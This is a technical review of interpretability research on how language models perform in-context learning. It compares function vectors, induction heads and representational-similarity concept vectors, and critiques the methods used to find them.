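*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) reported a similar effect at about the same time, without selecting heads. They took the whole hidden state at the last arrow as the task vector and patched it into a second prompt that had no examples, a method Dong and colleagues later adopted. The original prompt ends in a dummy query, such as "plum", so the vector cannot contain the test word. Later layers must get that word from the position before the arrow in the second prompt.

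With the task vector in place of examples, the seven models kept about 80 to 90 per cent of their accuracy across 18 tasks. For antonyms, LLaMA 13B scored 19 per cent with no examples, 74 per cent with the task vector and 80 per cent with examples. Its score without examples was the lowest of the seven. Given only a word and an arrow, the other models produced the right antonym 33 to 43 per cent of the time, but they almost never turned a verb into a gerund without examples. Antonymy is therefore easy to trigger, and part of the task vector's success comes from the models' existing tendency to give antonyms.

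Hendel and colleagues also put the vector in competition with real examples. They gave a model examples of one task and inserted the vector for another:

| Examples in the prompt | Inserted vector | Accuracy on the inserted task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Upper case | 77 |
| Last item in a list | First item in a list | 78 |
| Past tense | Gerund | 95 |

The model mostly followed the vector, although it could still attend to the examples. This is good evidence that the state at the arrow controls the task from that layer on. It is weaker evidence about how the state represents the task, because the transplant moves the whole state at once.

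### Function-vector heads and induction heads

An older explanation of in-context learning relies on induction heads. When a token appears a second time, an induction head attends to the token that followed it the first time and makes the model more likely to output that token again. After "hot cold … hot", it promotes "cold". This copying can't by itself produce "dirty" after "clean" if neither word appeared earlier in the prompt. But three of the ten function-vector heads in GPT-J also behaved like induction heads on random repeated tokens, so Todd and colleagues could not rule out a connection between the two kinds of head.

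Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They measured induction by repeating a sequence of 50 random tokens and recording how strongly each head attended to the token that an induction head should attend to. For function vectors, they used Todd and colleagues' patching score. The top 2 per cent of heads on each score did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent in the other five. The scores are still related, since function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa.

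They then disabled heads by replacing each head's output with an average over the whole set of tasks. This tests whether task performance depends on a head, whereas patching tests whether the head's output can help restore that performance. Disabling function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than disabling induction heads, especially in larger models.

Some of the damage from disabling induction heads came from heads that were also function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt left the top function-vector heads intact, disabling induction heads in models above a billion parameters did about as little harm as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads while leaving the top induction heads intact still did substantial harm. Yin and Steinhardt chose the heads using one set of tasks and measured the damage on another.

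Earlier work favoured induction heads partly because it used a different measure: how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, disabling induction heads did more harm than disabling function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap was smaller in larger models.

The two kinds of head also develop at different times. In checkpoints of the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up as function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier, but Yin and Steinhardt saw no function-vector heads turn into induction heads. They suggest that induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also consider whether function-vector heads simply combine induction with another mechanism, but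 this fits poorly with their finding that disabling function-vector heads with low induction scores still harms performance. Neither explanation is settled. Accuracy on tasks with examples began to rise when the induction heads appeared, well before the function-vector heads did, so something other than function-vector heads must support the early improvement.

Attention heads with low individual patching scores can still have a large effect together. Heads in Llama 2 7B had very low scores compared with those in most other models, but adding their summed outputs still restored most of the model's accuracy on shuffled prompts.

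### How individual examples add up

A function vector averages over many prompts, which hides how any one prompt produces it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, studied single prompts in six Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models. They computed a function vector for each prompt, then blocked attention so that the last token could attend only to the query and one example. This gave a separate vector $v_i$ for each example. They tested whether the full vector is a weighted sum of these:

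$$v \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

The weight $w_i$ depends on the example's position and is the same for every prompt in a batch. In Gemma 2 2B, the mean cosine between the real vector and the weighted sum was at least 0.925, and the sum explained at least 87.5 per cent of the variation. Adding the weighted sum to prompts without examples also recovered most of the real vector's effect.

Although an attention head's output is a weighted sum over tokens, Wang and colleagues point out that the weights depend nonlinearly on the whole prompt, so removing the other examples could have changed the result. When they reconstructed each vector from the examples of a different prompt for the same task, the cosine was still often 0.80 to 0.85. Most of a prompt's function vector is therefore common to all prompts for the task, and a smaller part depends on the particular examples. This fits the view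 that each example contributes roughly the same task signal, but it also means that the high cosines are less impressive than they look.

Dong and colleagues had conjectured that a task vector combines the examples linearly and that this combination acts like a single worked example. The additive result supports only the first conjecture.

In ordinary tasks, the heads tend to attend more to later examples. Wang and colleagues also built ambiguous prompts, in which "let → let" could illustrate either the past tense or copying, while "make → made" fits only the past tense. With ten examples, the unambiguous examples received 32 per cent of the attention when the researchers prevented examples from influencing one another, and 61 per cent when they allowed it. Most of the improvement in the vectors came from this shift in attention. Changes in the information that the heads carried from each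 example helped less often.

Wang and colleagues did not test antonyms. An equivalent antonym prompt might mix "fair → unfair", which also fits the rule "add un-", with "hot → cold", which does not. If antonymy works like their other tasks, "hot → cold" should contribute more to the function vector than "fair → unfair".

### Why a causal score does not establish an abstract representation

The AIE measures how much a head's output raises the probability of the right answer on a particular set of prompts. It tests heads one at a time, so it can miss joint effects. If the answer becomes likely only when two heads both carry the signal, patching either one alone would change little, and both would score near zero. In 2025, Opiełka and colleagues found that many heads that encode a relation consistently have low causal scores, and inferred that such information plays only a small role in predicting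 the next token. They may be right, but single-head patching cannot rule out a larger joint effect.

Testing more formats does not solve the problem by itself. In 2026, Opiełka and colleagues averaged the AIE over open-ended English, another language and multiple choice. A head with effects of 0.09, 0 and 0 in the three formats gets the same average as a head with 0.03 in each, although only the second helps in all of them. Even equal effects would not show that the head produces the same vector each time, because the standard procedure patches in an average from clean prompts of the same format. (They also tried patching between formats, which is a stricter test.)

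A simple model shows what the score leaves out. Suppose that a head's average output on clean prompts is $r + \varphi$, where $r$ specifies the relation and $\varphi$ the format. The corrupted prompts have the same format but no consistent relation, so there the output is only $\varphi$. Patching changes the head's output by

$$(r + \varphi) - \varphi = r$$

The format part cancels, so its size has no effect on the score. The function vector, however, includes all of $r + \varphi$. If $r$ has length 1, and the format parts for English and multiple choice have length 5 and are perpendicular to $r$ and to each other, the cosine between the two vectors is

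$$\frac{1}{1 + 25} \approx 0.04$$

The vectors would look almost unrelated even though the same $r$ produced the causal effect in both formats. A head that used two unrelated vectors for antonymy, each equally effective in its own format, could have the same AIE.

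## Similarity evidence: how concept vectors are found

Opiełka and colleagues look for heads whose outputs for antonyms stay similar across formats. They compare the outputs directly using representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience.

### From brain scans to attention heads

In *Representational similarity analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) wanted to test computer models of the brain against measurements of brain activity. But a brain scanner measures activity in small blocks of tissue, a model has artificial neurons, and nobody knows which block corresponds to which neuron. The same problem arises when researchers compare brain activity between two people, or between a person and a monkey.

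They proposed comparing patterns of similarity instead. Suppose a person looks at pictures of a face, a dog and a chair. Researchers can measure how much the brain activity differs between each pair of pictures, then do the same for a model's activity. Each set of measurements forms a table with the pictures as its rows and columns, so researchers can compare the two tables even though they can't compare the activity directly.

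One of the two tables can also come from a hypothesis. In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) describe a researcher who expects a brain region to represent certain stimuli alike because they share a meaning, and writes this prediction as a table. Opiełka and colleagues use RSA this way, with prompts as the stimuli and a single attention head in place of the brain region. Their hypothesis is that the head produces similar outputs for prompts with the same relation.

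### Scoring a head

The procedure for one head has four steps:

1. Run the model on all N prompts and record the head's output at the last token of each.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity of every pair of outputs, which gives an N × N similarity matrix.
3. Make a second N × N matrix, the design matrix, with a 1 for every pair of prompts that share a concept, whatever their format, and a 0 for every other pair.
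4. Calculate Spearman's rank correlation between the two matrices, using only the entries below the diagonal. (The entries above it are duplicates, and those on it compare each prompt with itself.)

The result is the head's concept RSA score. Take four prompts, one for antonyms and one for categories (apple → fruit) in each of two formats. They form six pairs. Here are invented similarities for a head X:

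| Pair of prompts | Similarity | Rank | Same concept? | Rank of that entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym open-ended, antonym multiple choice | 0.7 | 6 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Category open-ended, category multiple choice | 0.6 | 5 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Antonym multiple choice, category multiple choice | 0.4 | 4 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Antonym open-ended, category open-ended | 0.3 | 3 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Antonym multiple choice, category open-ended | 0.2 | 2 | 0 | 2.5 |
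| Antonym open-ended, category multiple choice | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |

Spearman's correlation is the ordinary correlation applied to ranks, and tied values share the average of their ranks. The four zeros would take ranks 1 to 4, so each gets 2.5, and the two ones get 5.5. Both columns of ranks have a mean of 3.5. Multiplying the deviations from it row by row and adding up gives 12, and the squared deviations add up to 17.5 and 12, so

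$$\rho = \frac{12}{\sqrt{17.5 \times 12}} \approx 0.83$$

The same similarities can be scored against a design matrix for format, which has a 1 for the pairs in the third and fourth rows. Those two pairs have ranks 4 and 3, and their mean rank of 3.5 equals that of the other four pairs, so the format score is 0. If a head grouped prompts by format, the high similarities would be in the third and fourth rows and the middling ones in the first two, and the head would score 0 for concept and 0.83 for format.

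Head X carries some information about format even though its format score is 0. Pairs that share only a format have a mean similarity of 0.35, compared with 0.15 for pairs that share nothing. The score is 0 because it compares same-format pairs with all other pairs, including same-concept pairs, which are even more similar.

The score also depends only on the order of the similarities. If every similarity in the table were ten times smaller, head X would still score 0.83, although its outputs for open-ended and multiple-choice antonyms would be nearly perpendicular. A high score therefore shows that a head separates relations, but we also need the cosines to know how similar its outputs for the same relation are across formats.

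Finally, the researchers rank all the heads by concept RSA score and take the set $C$ of those at the top. The concept vector for prompt $p$ is the sum of their outputs:

$$c(p) = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in C} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

For steering, they average these vectors over the prompts for one relation in one format. The length of a head's output vector doesn't affect whether the head is selected, but heads with longer outputs contribute more to the sum, even when their scores are the same.

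### The highest possible score

Head X ranks both same-concept pairs above all the others, which is the best possible ranking, but it scores 0.83 rather than 1. The two sets of ranks cannot match exactly because the design matrix contains only two values, while the similarities are all different.

How high a perfect head can score depends on $p$, the share of pairs that have the same concept. Divide the ranks by the number of pairs so that they run from 0 to 1. In a perfect ordering, the same-concept pairs fill the top share $p$ and have a mean rank of $1 - p/2$, while the rest have a mean of $(1-p)/2$. The difference is always ½. The correlation between a ranking and a variable that is 0 or 1 equals this difference, times the standard deviation of the 0–1 variable, divided by the standard deviation of the ranks:

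$$\rho_{\max} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sqrt{1/12}} = \sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

The formula assumes many pairs. With only six, as above, the exact ceiling is slightly higher (0.83 instead of 0.82). It gives these values for the two studies:

| Score | Prompts | Share of pairs marked 1 | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept, 2025 (three verbal concepts) | 450 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| Concept, 2026 (seven concepts) | 1,050 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
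| Question type, 2026 (open-ended or multiple choice) | 1,050 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

In 2025, Opiełka and colleagues found a highest concept RSA score of 0.75 for the verbal concepts, which is 92 per cent of the maximum possible score. The score equals that maximum multiplied by $(2A - 1)$, where $A$ is the probability that a randomly chosen same-concept pair is more similar than a randomly chosen different-concept pair. A score of 0.75 therefore corresponds to an $A$ of about 0.96.

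To reach that level, the best head must carry some information about the relation across all three formats. Only about a third of the same-concept pairs in the 2025 data come from the same format. A head that grouped those pairs together but treated all other same-concept pairs like pairs with different concepts would score about 0.27. If it also grouped same-concept pairs across languages, but not between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, it would score about 0.45.

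The ceilings also make some comparisons misleading. A score of 0.55 would be mediocre in the 2025 study but close to perfect in the 2026 one. In 2026 the researchers also plotted concept and question-type scores for the same vectors, which have ceilings of 0.60 and 0.86. Concept vectors can fairly be compared with function vectors on either score, but a higher question-type score doesn't show that a vector encodes question type more strongly than concept.

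Nili and colleagues recommend the rank correlation Kendall's tau-a instead of Spearman's when one of the competing hypotheses predicts many ties, because Spearman's tends to favour a crude hypothesis with two categories over a more detailed one that is true. Switching to tau-a would not change which heads Opiełka and colleagues select. For a fixed design matrix of zeros and ones, both measures increase with $A$, so they rank the heads in the same order. The choice would matter for other questions, such as whether a head represents antonyms and synonyms as somewhat alike or represents every pair of relations as equally different.

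### Three verbal concepts in two models

The 2025 study used Llama 3.1, a family of open models from Meta, in its 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions. It covered three verbal concepts in three presentations, with 50 prompts for each combination and five solved examples in each prompt:

| Concept | English or from English | Other language | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | English | French | English |
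| Category | English | Spanish | English |
| Translation | English to French | German to Spanish | English to French |

For both models, the concept vector was the sum of the outputs of the three heads with the highest concept scores. The highest-scoring heads were in the early to middle layers. In the 70B model, vectors for the same concept had a mean similarity of 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Vectors for different concepts were less similar. The representation therefore changes with language and prompt format, but much less than the prompts do.

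Function vectors, by contrast, grouped by concept across languages only when the prompts were open-ended. The multiple-choice prompts all fell into one cluster, with antonyms and categories mixed together. The two kinds of vector differed in the number of heads summed as well as in how the researchers selected those heads. Function vectors summed 20 heads in the smaller model and 100 in the larger one, and a sum of 100 heads could easily contain more information about format than a sum of three. The 2026 study removed this problem by using the same number of heads for both kinds of vector.

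RSA can score a head for any attribute that the prompts share, so Opiełka and colleagues also made design matrices for the language of the answer, whether the answer is a word or a letter, and whether it already appears in the prompt. The heads that made up the function vector carried some information about every attribute, but the most about the kind of task. Across the whole model, the highest-scoring heads for question type and for whether the answer appears in the prompt were in early layers, while those for the answer's language and for whether it is a word or a letter were in late layers. This order is consistent with the model identifying the layout first, then the relation, and preparing the form of the answer last, but the location of the best heads is only indirect evidence for that.

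Concept vectors sometimes identified the right relation when the model gave the wrong answer. The model gave 132 wrong answers on the 300 open-ended prompts, and the vectors for these still clustered by concept. The researchers conclude that concept heads detect the concept, and that later layers may or may not use this information. But they counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected word, and many words have several antonyms. A model that answers "light" when the expected opposite of "heavy" is "slight" has still done the task correctly. The researchers acknowledge that such ambiguous questions may account for some of the errors, and in those cases the model's answer is consistent with the concept it represents.

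Concept vectors also depend on the number of examples in the prompt. With one example, the 70B model's concept vectors grouped mainly by surface form, as function vectors do. The second example produced the largest change, and the vectors then began to group by concept. The concept RSA score and the model's average accuracy rose together up to about five examples and then levelled off. The model may need several examples to work out the relation. Alternatively, each example may add some information about its own words, which averages out over more examples and makes the vectors more alike even if the part that represents the relation stays the same. Either way, the parallel rise is weak evidence that accuracy depends on concept vectors, since more examples should improve both the RSA score and accuracy.

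### Seven concepts in four models

In 2026, Opiełka and colleagues added synonyms, causes and effects (stumble → fall), past tenses and plurals to the three earlier concepts. They wrote 50 prompts for each of the seven concepts in each of three formats, 1,050 in total. They tested the same two Llama models and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with 7 and 72 billion parameters.

Concept vectors had higher concept scores and lower question-type scores than function vectors in all four models, regardless of how many heads the researchers summed. In Llama 3.1 70B, with five heads in each vector, the mean similarity between prompts with the same format type was 0.90 for function vectors and 0.55 for concept vectors. Lower is better because most of these pairs share a format but not a relation. A function vector from a multiple-choice antonym prompt is thus almost the same as one from a multiple-choice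 plural prompt, while function vectors for the same relation in open-ended and multiple-choice prompts are nearly orthogonal. Concept vectors contain less information about format, but clearly still some.

The multiple-choice prompts may cluster together because their correct answer is always a letter. To check, the researchers wrote multiple-choice prompts without letters, in which the model had to write out the chosen word. The function vectors for these prompts still clustered by format in Llama 3.1 70B, so the letters can't be the whole explanation. The new prompts also ended in a colon, like the open-ended ones, so a difference in the last token is unlikely to be the only cause. However, the multiple-choice prompts still contained the answer, so the model could be copying a word there and producing a new one in the open-ended format. The control doesn't separate this difference from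 the effect of the multiple-choice layout.

A few heads specialised in multiple choice might also hide a shared representation in the rest of the function vector. The researchers compared the ten heads with the highest causal scores in each format. Three heads were in the top ten for all three formats, and six were in the top ten only for multiple choice. If function vectors contained a format-independent representation of the relation, it would most likely be in the three common heads. These heads did group prompts by concept within multiple choice, but their outputs for the same concept in open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were still nearly orthogonal. The researchers infer that function vectors contain no abstract representation that is linearly accessible in the same way across formats.

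That inference is too strong, because a large format part can hide a relation part that is the same in every format. The paper's figure of 0.90 fits this explanation. If all these parts are perpendicular to each other and the format part accounts for 90 per cent of each vector's squared length, two multiple-choice prompts with different relations have a cosine of 0.90. An open-ended and a multiple-choice antonym prompt then have a cosine of 0.10, even though their relation parts are identical. Subtracting each format's average vector before comparing would remove the format part and show whether the rest is the same across formats.

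The multiple-choice prompts in the 2026 study also had two fewer examples than the open-ended ones. In the 2025 study, concept vectors became more consistent as prompts included more examples, up to about five, so some of the remaining difference between formats may come from the number of examples.

### Selecting and testing on the same prompts

The comparison of concept vectors and function vectors is partly circular. The researchers choose concept heads for having the highest concept RSA scores, then report that vectors made from these heads have higher concept RSA scores than function vectors. They use separate prompts for the steering experiments but describe no separate set for the similarity comparison.

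Neuroscientists call this problem double dipping. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues selected parts of a brain scan that responded differently to different conditions, then used the same data to test whether activity in those parts revealed what people were looking at and which judgement they were making about it. Both tests were over 90 per cent accurate, but the same analysis gave equivalent results on random numbers. When they selected the brain areas using independent data, accuracy on the real scans fell to about 75 per cent for what people were looking at and to chance for the judgement. They also checked 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008 and found that 42 per cent contained at least one analysis with this flaw.

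Chance alone can't explain the concept heads, however. The 450 prompts in the 2025 study form 101,025 pairs. If a head's similarities were pure noise, its score would have a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{101{,}025} \approx 0.003$, and the best of 5,000 such heads would score around 0.01. Real heads have more structured outputs, but noise still falls far short of producing 0.75. The selection can still exaggerate the gap between concept vectors and function vectors, because only the concept heads were picked on this measure.

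A more serious concern is that the heads may not work as well for relations and formats that were not used to choose them. Testing them on new prompts of the same kinds would not settle this. A stricter test would select heads using six relations and measure their consistency on the seventh, or select them using English and French prompts and test them on multiple choice. If heads chosen without antonym prompts still grouped antonyms together across formats, that would be much better evidence that they represent relations in general.

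### What the concept score can miss or mistake

The score averages over all relations, so a head that represents only antonymy would score poorly. A head whose outputs were alike for all antonym prompts and followed no pattern for anything else would order one-seventh of the same-concept pairs correctly and the rest at random. In the 2026 study, it would score about 0.09 out of a possible 0.60, and the method would pass over it even though it encodes antonymy perfectly. Opiełka and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion may miss such heads and suggest scoring each concept separately.

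The opposite error is also possible, where a head treats antonyms and synonyms as one relation but separates the other five perfectly. Only one in 21 different-concept pairs matches an antonym prompt with a synonym prompt, so this head would still score about 0.58, close to the maximum. A head could therefore score high across the seven relations without distinguishing "opposite" from "same meaning".

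A head may also score highly by detecting the kind of words in a prompt rather than the relation between them. Antonym prompts contain many adjectives ("resistant", "hairy", "goofy"), category prompts contain nouns, and past-tense prompts contain verbs. This remains true when the words are translated or presented as multiple choice, where the wrong options come from the same list as the right answers. A head that detected only adjectives would therefore group antonym prompts together in every format and separate them from most other relations. Comparison with synonym prompts is the best protection against this, because they contain similar words. A cleaner test would use the same query words for both relations, so that the answer to "hot" is "cold" in one set of prompts and "warm" in the other, and score heads only on whether they distinguish the two sets.

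### When similarity and function come apart

Even a correct similarity matrix can be a poor guide to what a network computes. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove this for networks with two linear layers, which compute $y = W_2 W_1 x$ and have the hidden representation $h = W_1 x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ leaves the output unchanged, because $Q^{-1}Q$ cancels. But the hidden representation becomes $Qh$, and the similarities between the representations of different items can change a great deal. They even arranged the hidden representations of a set of items in the shape of an elephant without changing the network's outputs.

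Some networks lack this freedom. Among all the solutions to a task, those with the smallest weights all have the same similarity matrix, which depends only on the training data. Networks that must tolerate noise in their weights also have to use representations that reflect the task. Tolerating noise in the inputs or performing well on new data doesn't require this. RSA is therefore more informative about some networks than others. Simulations with nonlinear networks followed the same principles, but the proof doesn't cover transformers.

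Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, found a related problem in nonlinear networks. When the inputs have a symmetry, many representations work equally well, from codes that keep features separate to codes that mix them as much as possible. These representations can have different similarity matrices, and continued training can make the matrix drift while the network computes the same function.

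For concept vectors, the most relevant criticism is that similarity measures favour strong signals. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small network to report two features of a 32-bit string. The easy feature was the value of one particular bit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other bits was odd or even. The network learned both perfectly. But Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy feature accounted for over 50 per cent of the variation in activity in the layer just before the output, and the hard one for only about 5 per cent.

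The gap arises partly because networks learn easy features first. When the researchers trained the network on the hard feature before the easy one, the gap narrowed but did not close. It also arises because there are more ways to compute a hard feature, and these produce different patterns of activity. The network still used the weak signal. Adding a vector along the hard feature's direction changed the network's answer about that feature and not the other, and the vector could be smaller than the one needed for the easy feature.

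RSA gave misleading results on these networks. Networks that computed odd-or-even features could look less similar to each other than to networks that computed only single bits. The 2024 paper found much the same pattern with cosine distance, which corresponds to the measure Opiełka and colleagues use.

In a language model, the format of a prompt is probably easier to compute than the relation. A bracket at the end is enough to identify multiple choice, whereas antonymy requires comparing the meanings of several pairs of words. If so, many heads should carry a strong format signal and a weak relation signal, even if later layers use both. The concept RSA score selects heads in which the relation is the dominant signal, so it misses heads that represent the relation weakly. A high score is therefore more informative than a low one. A low score for a causal head doesn't establish that the head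 represents antonymy differently in each format. Opiełka and colleagues (2025) mention this bias as a limitation, but only when discussing their failure to find consistent vectors for "previous" and "next".

A different similarity measure would not necessarily help. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) point out that a measure that ignored signal strength would give equal weight to noise, which makes up much of a network's activity. Causal tests are better at confirming that a feature matters, but researchers usually choose what to test from the strong signals they have already found. Because antonymy is a relation known in advance, researchers could look for it more directly by training a linear classifier to recognise antonym prompts from a head's output in open-ended English, then testing it on French and multiple-choice prompts. A classifier can find a consistent direction even when that direction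 makes up too little of the output to have much effect on cosine similarity.

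## Whether the two methods pick out the same attention heads

If a model produces its answers from one shared representation of antonymy, the heads that carry it should score high on both measures. To test this, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) ranked every head in four models by average indirect effect and by concept RSA score, then counted the heads in the top K of both lists.

### The overlap compared with chance

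Two random lists would also have some heads in common. In a model with N heads, each of the K heads on one list has a probability of K/N of being on the other, so the expected overlap is

$$K \times \frac{K}{N} = \frac{K^2}{N}$$

The table shows the actual overlap, with the expected number in brackets.

| Model | Heads | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 20 | K = 50 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 0 (0.02) | 1 (0.1) | 1 (0.4) | 12 (2.4) | 28 (9.8) |
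| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 0 (0.005) | 0 (0.02) | 0 (0.08) | 1 (0.5) | 6 (2.0) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 784 | 0 (0.03) | 0 (0.1) | 4 (0.5) | 15 (3.2) | 39 (12.8) |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5,120 | 0 (0.005) | 0 (0.02) | 1 (0.08) | 3 (0.5) | 13 (2.0) |

The top five causal heads and the top five concept heads don't overlap in any model, so the two methods don't find the same heads. But this lack of overlap isn't evidence that the scores are unrelated. Even if the top causal heads in Llama 3.1 70B were ten times as likely as other heads to be top concept heads, we would expect an overlap of only 0.05 heads.

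The longer lists show that the two scores are related. At K = 100, the overlap is about three times that expected by chance in three of the models and almost seven times in Qwen 2.5 72B. Opiełka and colleagues call an overlap significant if two random lists would match or exceed it less than 5 per cent of the time. Eight entries in the table are significant: all four at K = 100, all but Llama 3.1 70B at K = 50, and the overlap of 4 for Qwen 2.5 7B at K = 20. "Largely disjoint" is still a fair description of the lists, since 61 to 94 of the top 100 causal heads are not among the top 100 concept heads.

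Some of the excess overlap may arise because both scores peak in similar layers. Two lists drawn at random from the same third of a model would overlap three times as much as lists drawn from all of it. For Llama 3.1 8B that would give 29 shared heads, and the observed number is 28. Comparing the lists with random heads from the same layers would show whether layer position explains all of the excess.

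The long lists also include many heads that hardly affect the answer, because most causal scores are close to zero and a list of 100 heads covers 13 per cent of the heads in Qwen 2.5 7B. The two methods' selections differ most clearly among the few heads with the largest effects, which Opiełka and colleagues use to build their vectors.

They also report that function vectors and concept vectors are orthogonal even when both come from the same format, and suggest that the model keeps the two kinds of information in separate subspaces. This result adds little evidence beyond the head counts, because sums of different heads' outputs should be nearly orthogonal unless something aligns them. Llama 3.1 70B has a residual stream of 8,192 dimensions, where two random vectors typically have a cosine of about 0.01 in magnitude.

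### Attempts to explain the split away

Patching may miss the concept heads only because researchers usually apply it to one format. In 2025, Opiełka and colleagues calculated causal scores for antonyms from English prompts alone, then from English, French and multiple-choice prompts together. The two top-100 lists shared 89 per cent of their heads, but this overlap is partly expected because the English prompts count towards both scores. If patching also has much smaller effects on multiple-choice prompts, the open-ended prompts will dominate the combined average.

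Patching between formats is a better test than the usual procedure, which stays within one format and could favour heads tied to it. In 2026, Opiełka and colleagues patched outputs from one format into another in Llama 3.1 70B. The last two columns show how many of the five most effective heads were among the top five causal heads and the top five concept heads from the main analysis.

| Output taken from | Inserted into | Largest average effect of one head | Causal heads | Concept heads |
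|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Other language | 0.22 | 4 | 0 |
| Other language | English | 0.41 | 4 | 0 |
| Multiple choice | English | 0.23 | 3 | 0 |
| Multiple choice | Other language | 0.12 | 4 | 0 |
| English | Multiple choice | 0.02 | 2 | 0 |
| Other language | Multiple choice | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |

Concept heads never appear, so the split isn't a side effect of patching within one format. The last two rows are weak evidence, though, because no head had much effect there, possibly because a corrupted multiple-choice prompt still contains the query and its four options. The model may already choose "dirty" for "clean" by association, which would leave patching little to restore.

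The third row is more surprising because a head's output from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the right open-ended answer by 23 percentage points, even though function vectors from the two formats are nearly orthogonal. Head 18 in layer 31 was among the five most effective in every combination, within and between formats. It must therefore be one of the three heads that ranked in the top ten for all three formats. The outputs of those three heads for open-ended and multiple-choice antonyms are also nearly orthogonal.

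Patching between formats would work if these outputs share a small component that encodes the relation, and a much larger component that encodes the format keeps their cosine similarity low. It would also work if later layers respond in the same way to two unrelated vectors, one for each format. To help decide between these explanations, one could subtract each format's mean output from the outputs of the common heads and patch in only the remainder.

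### When the relation is right and the answer is wrong

In the 2025 study by Opiełka and colleagues, concept vectors still grouped prompts by relation when the model's answer was marked wrong. Some of those answers were probably acceptable antonyms, so the result needs to be confirmed on a task with unambiguous answers.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, studied analogies such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to", where the answer is George Orwell. They tested three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and removed relations that could have several correct answers. They kept only analogies for which the model knew both facts when asked directly, so a wrong answer was unlikely to come from not knowing who wrote a book, for example. They also dropped analogies that the model could complete without seeing the first pair.

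To test whether the model had encoded the relation, they copied its activation at "Jane Austen" or "1984" into another prompt, which led the model to describe the activation in words. They counted the relation as encoded if the description included it. In Qwen 2.5 14B, they recovered the relation much less often when the model got the analogy wrong. Information about the individual entities was equally available whether the model got the analogy right or wrong.

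They then tried to correct the wrong answers in two steps. First, they replaced the opening pair with a pair that had the same relation, taken from an analogy the model had solved. If the answer was still wrong, they copied the activation at the second entity ("Jane Austen") to the word "as", which links the two halves of the sentence.

| Errors repaired | Llama 2 13B | Gemma 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
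| By a new first pair (% of all errors) | 32.3 | 38.4 | 35.6 |
| By copying (% of the remaining errors) | 25.9 | 38.1 | 30.5 |
| By either step (% of all errors) | 49.8 | 61.9 | 55.3 |

Copying adds nothing from outside the prompt, so when it repairs an error, useful information was present at "Jane Austen" but did not reach the answer. This is better evidence for a gap between encoding and applying a relation than the clustering of concept vectors, because copying changes the model's answer. The percentages of errors repaired are probably too high, though, because Lee and colleagues tried every combination of source and destination layers, over 2,000 in the Qwen model, and reported the one that repaired the most answers.

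The two studies disagree about how often a model fails because it hasn't encoded the relation. Lee and colleagues found that the relation was often missing when the model failed, but in the 2025 study, the concept vectors for wrong answers looked much like those for right ones. The number of examples may explain the difference. Each analogy in Lee and colleagues' study has only one complete pair, and concept vectors in the 2025 study also grouped mainly by surface form when the prompt contained one example. With five examples, a model has more chances to identify the relation, so a larger share of its errors should occur after it has done so.

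### Detection and execution, or a backup circuit

Opiełka and colleagues offer two hypotheses about how the two sets of heads are related. In the first, concept heads detect the relation and function-vector heads apply it. They compare this to the account in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2024), where an encoder turns the examples into a representation of the task and a decoder turns that representation into an answer.

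Under the second hypothesis, the two sets work independently and the concept heads are a backup circuit. Models can compensate for damage. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled single attention layers while a model recalled facts and found that another layer made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and might be expected to encourage such redundancy.

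The two sets of heads are in similar layers, which fits the backup hypothesis slightly better. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so a concept head can pass information only to function-vector heads in later layers. But the comparison uses layer averages, which don't show whether the most important concept heads come before the most important function-vector heads.

The low causal scores of concept heads count against the simplest form of both hypotheses. If function-vector heads read the relation from a concept head, patching that concept head should improve the answer through them. If a concept head were a backup that could produce the answer without the function-vector heads, patching it should also help, because a corrupted prompt gives those heads no consistent relation to use.

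Both hypotheses remain possible if concept heads work only as a group, because patching one head at a time can miss joint effects. Removing one head at a time can also miss them. For example, if four heads carry the relation and later layers need only two of them, removing any one head does not change the output.

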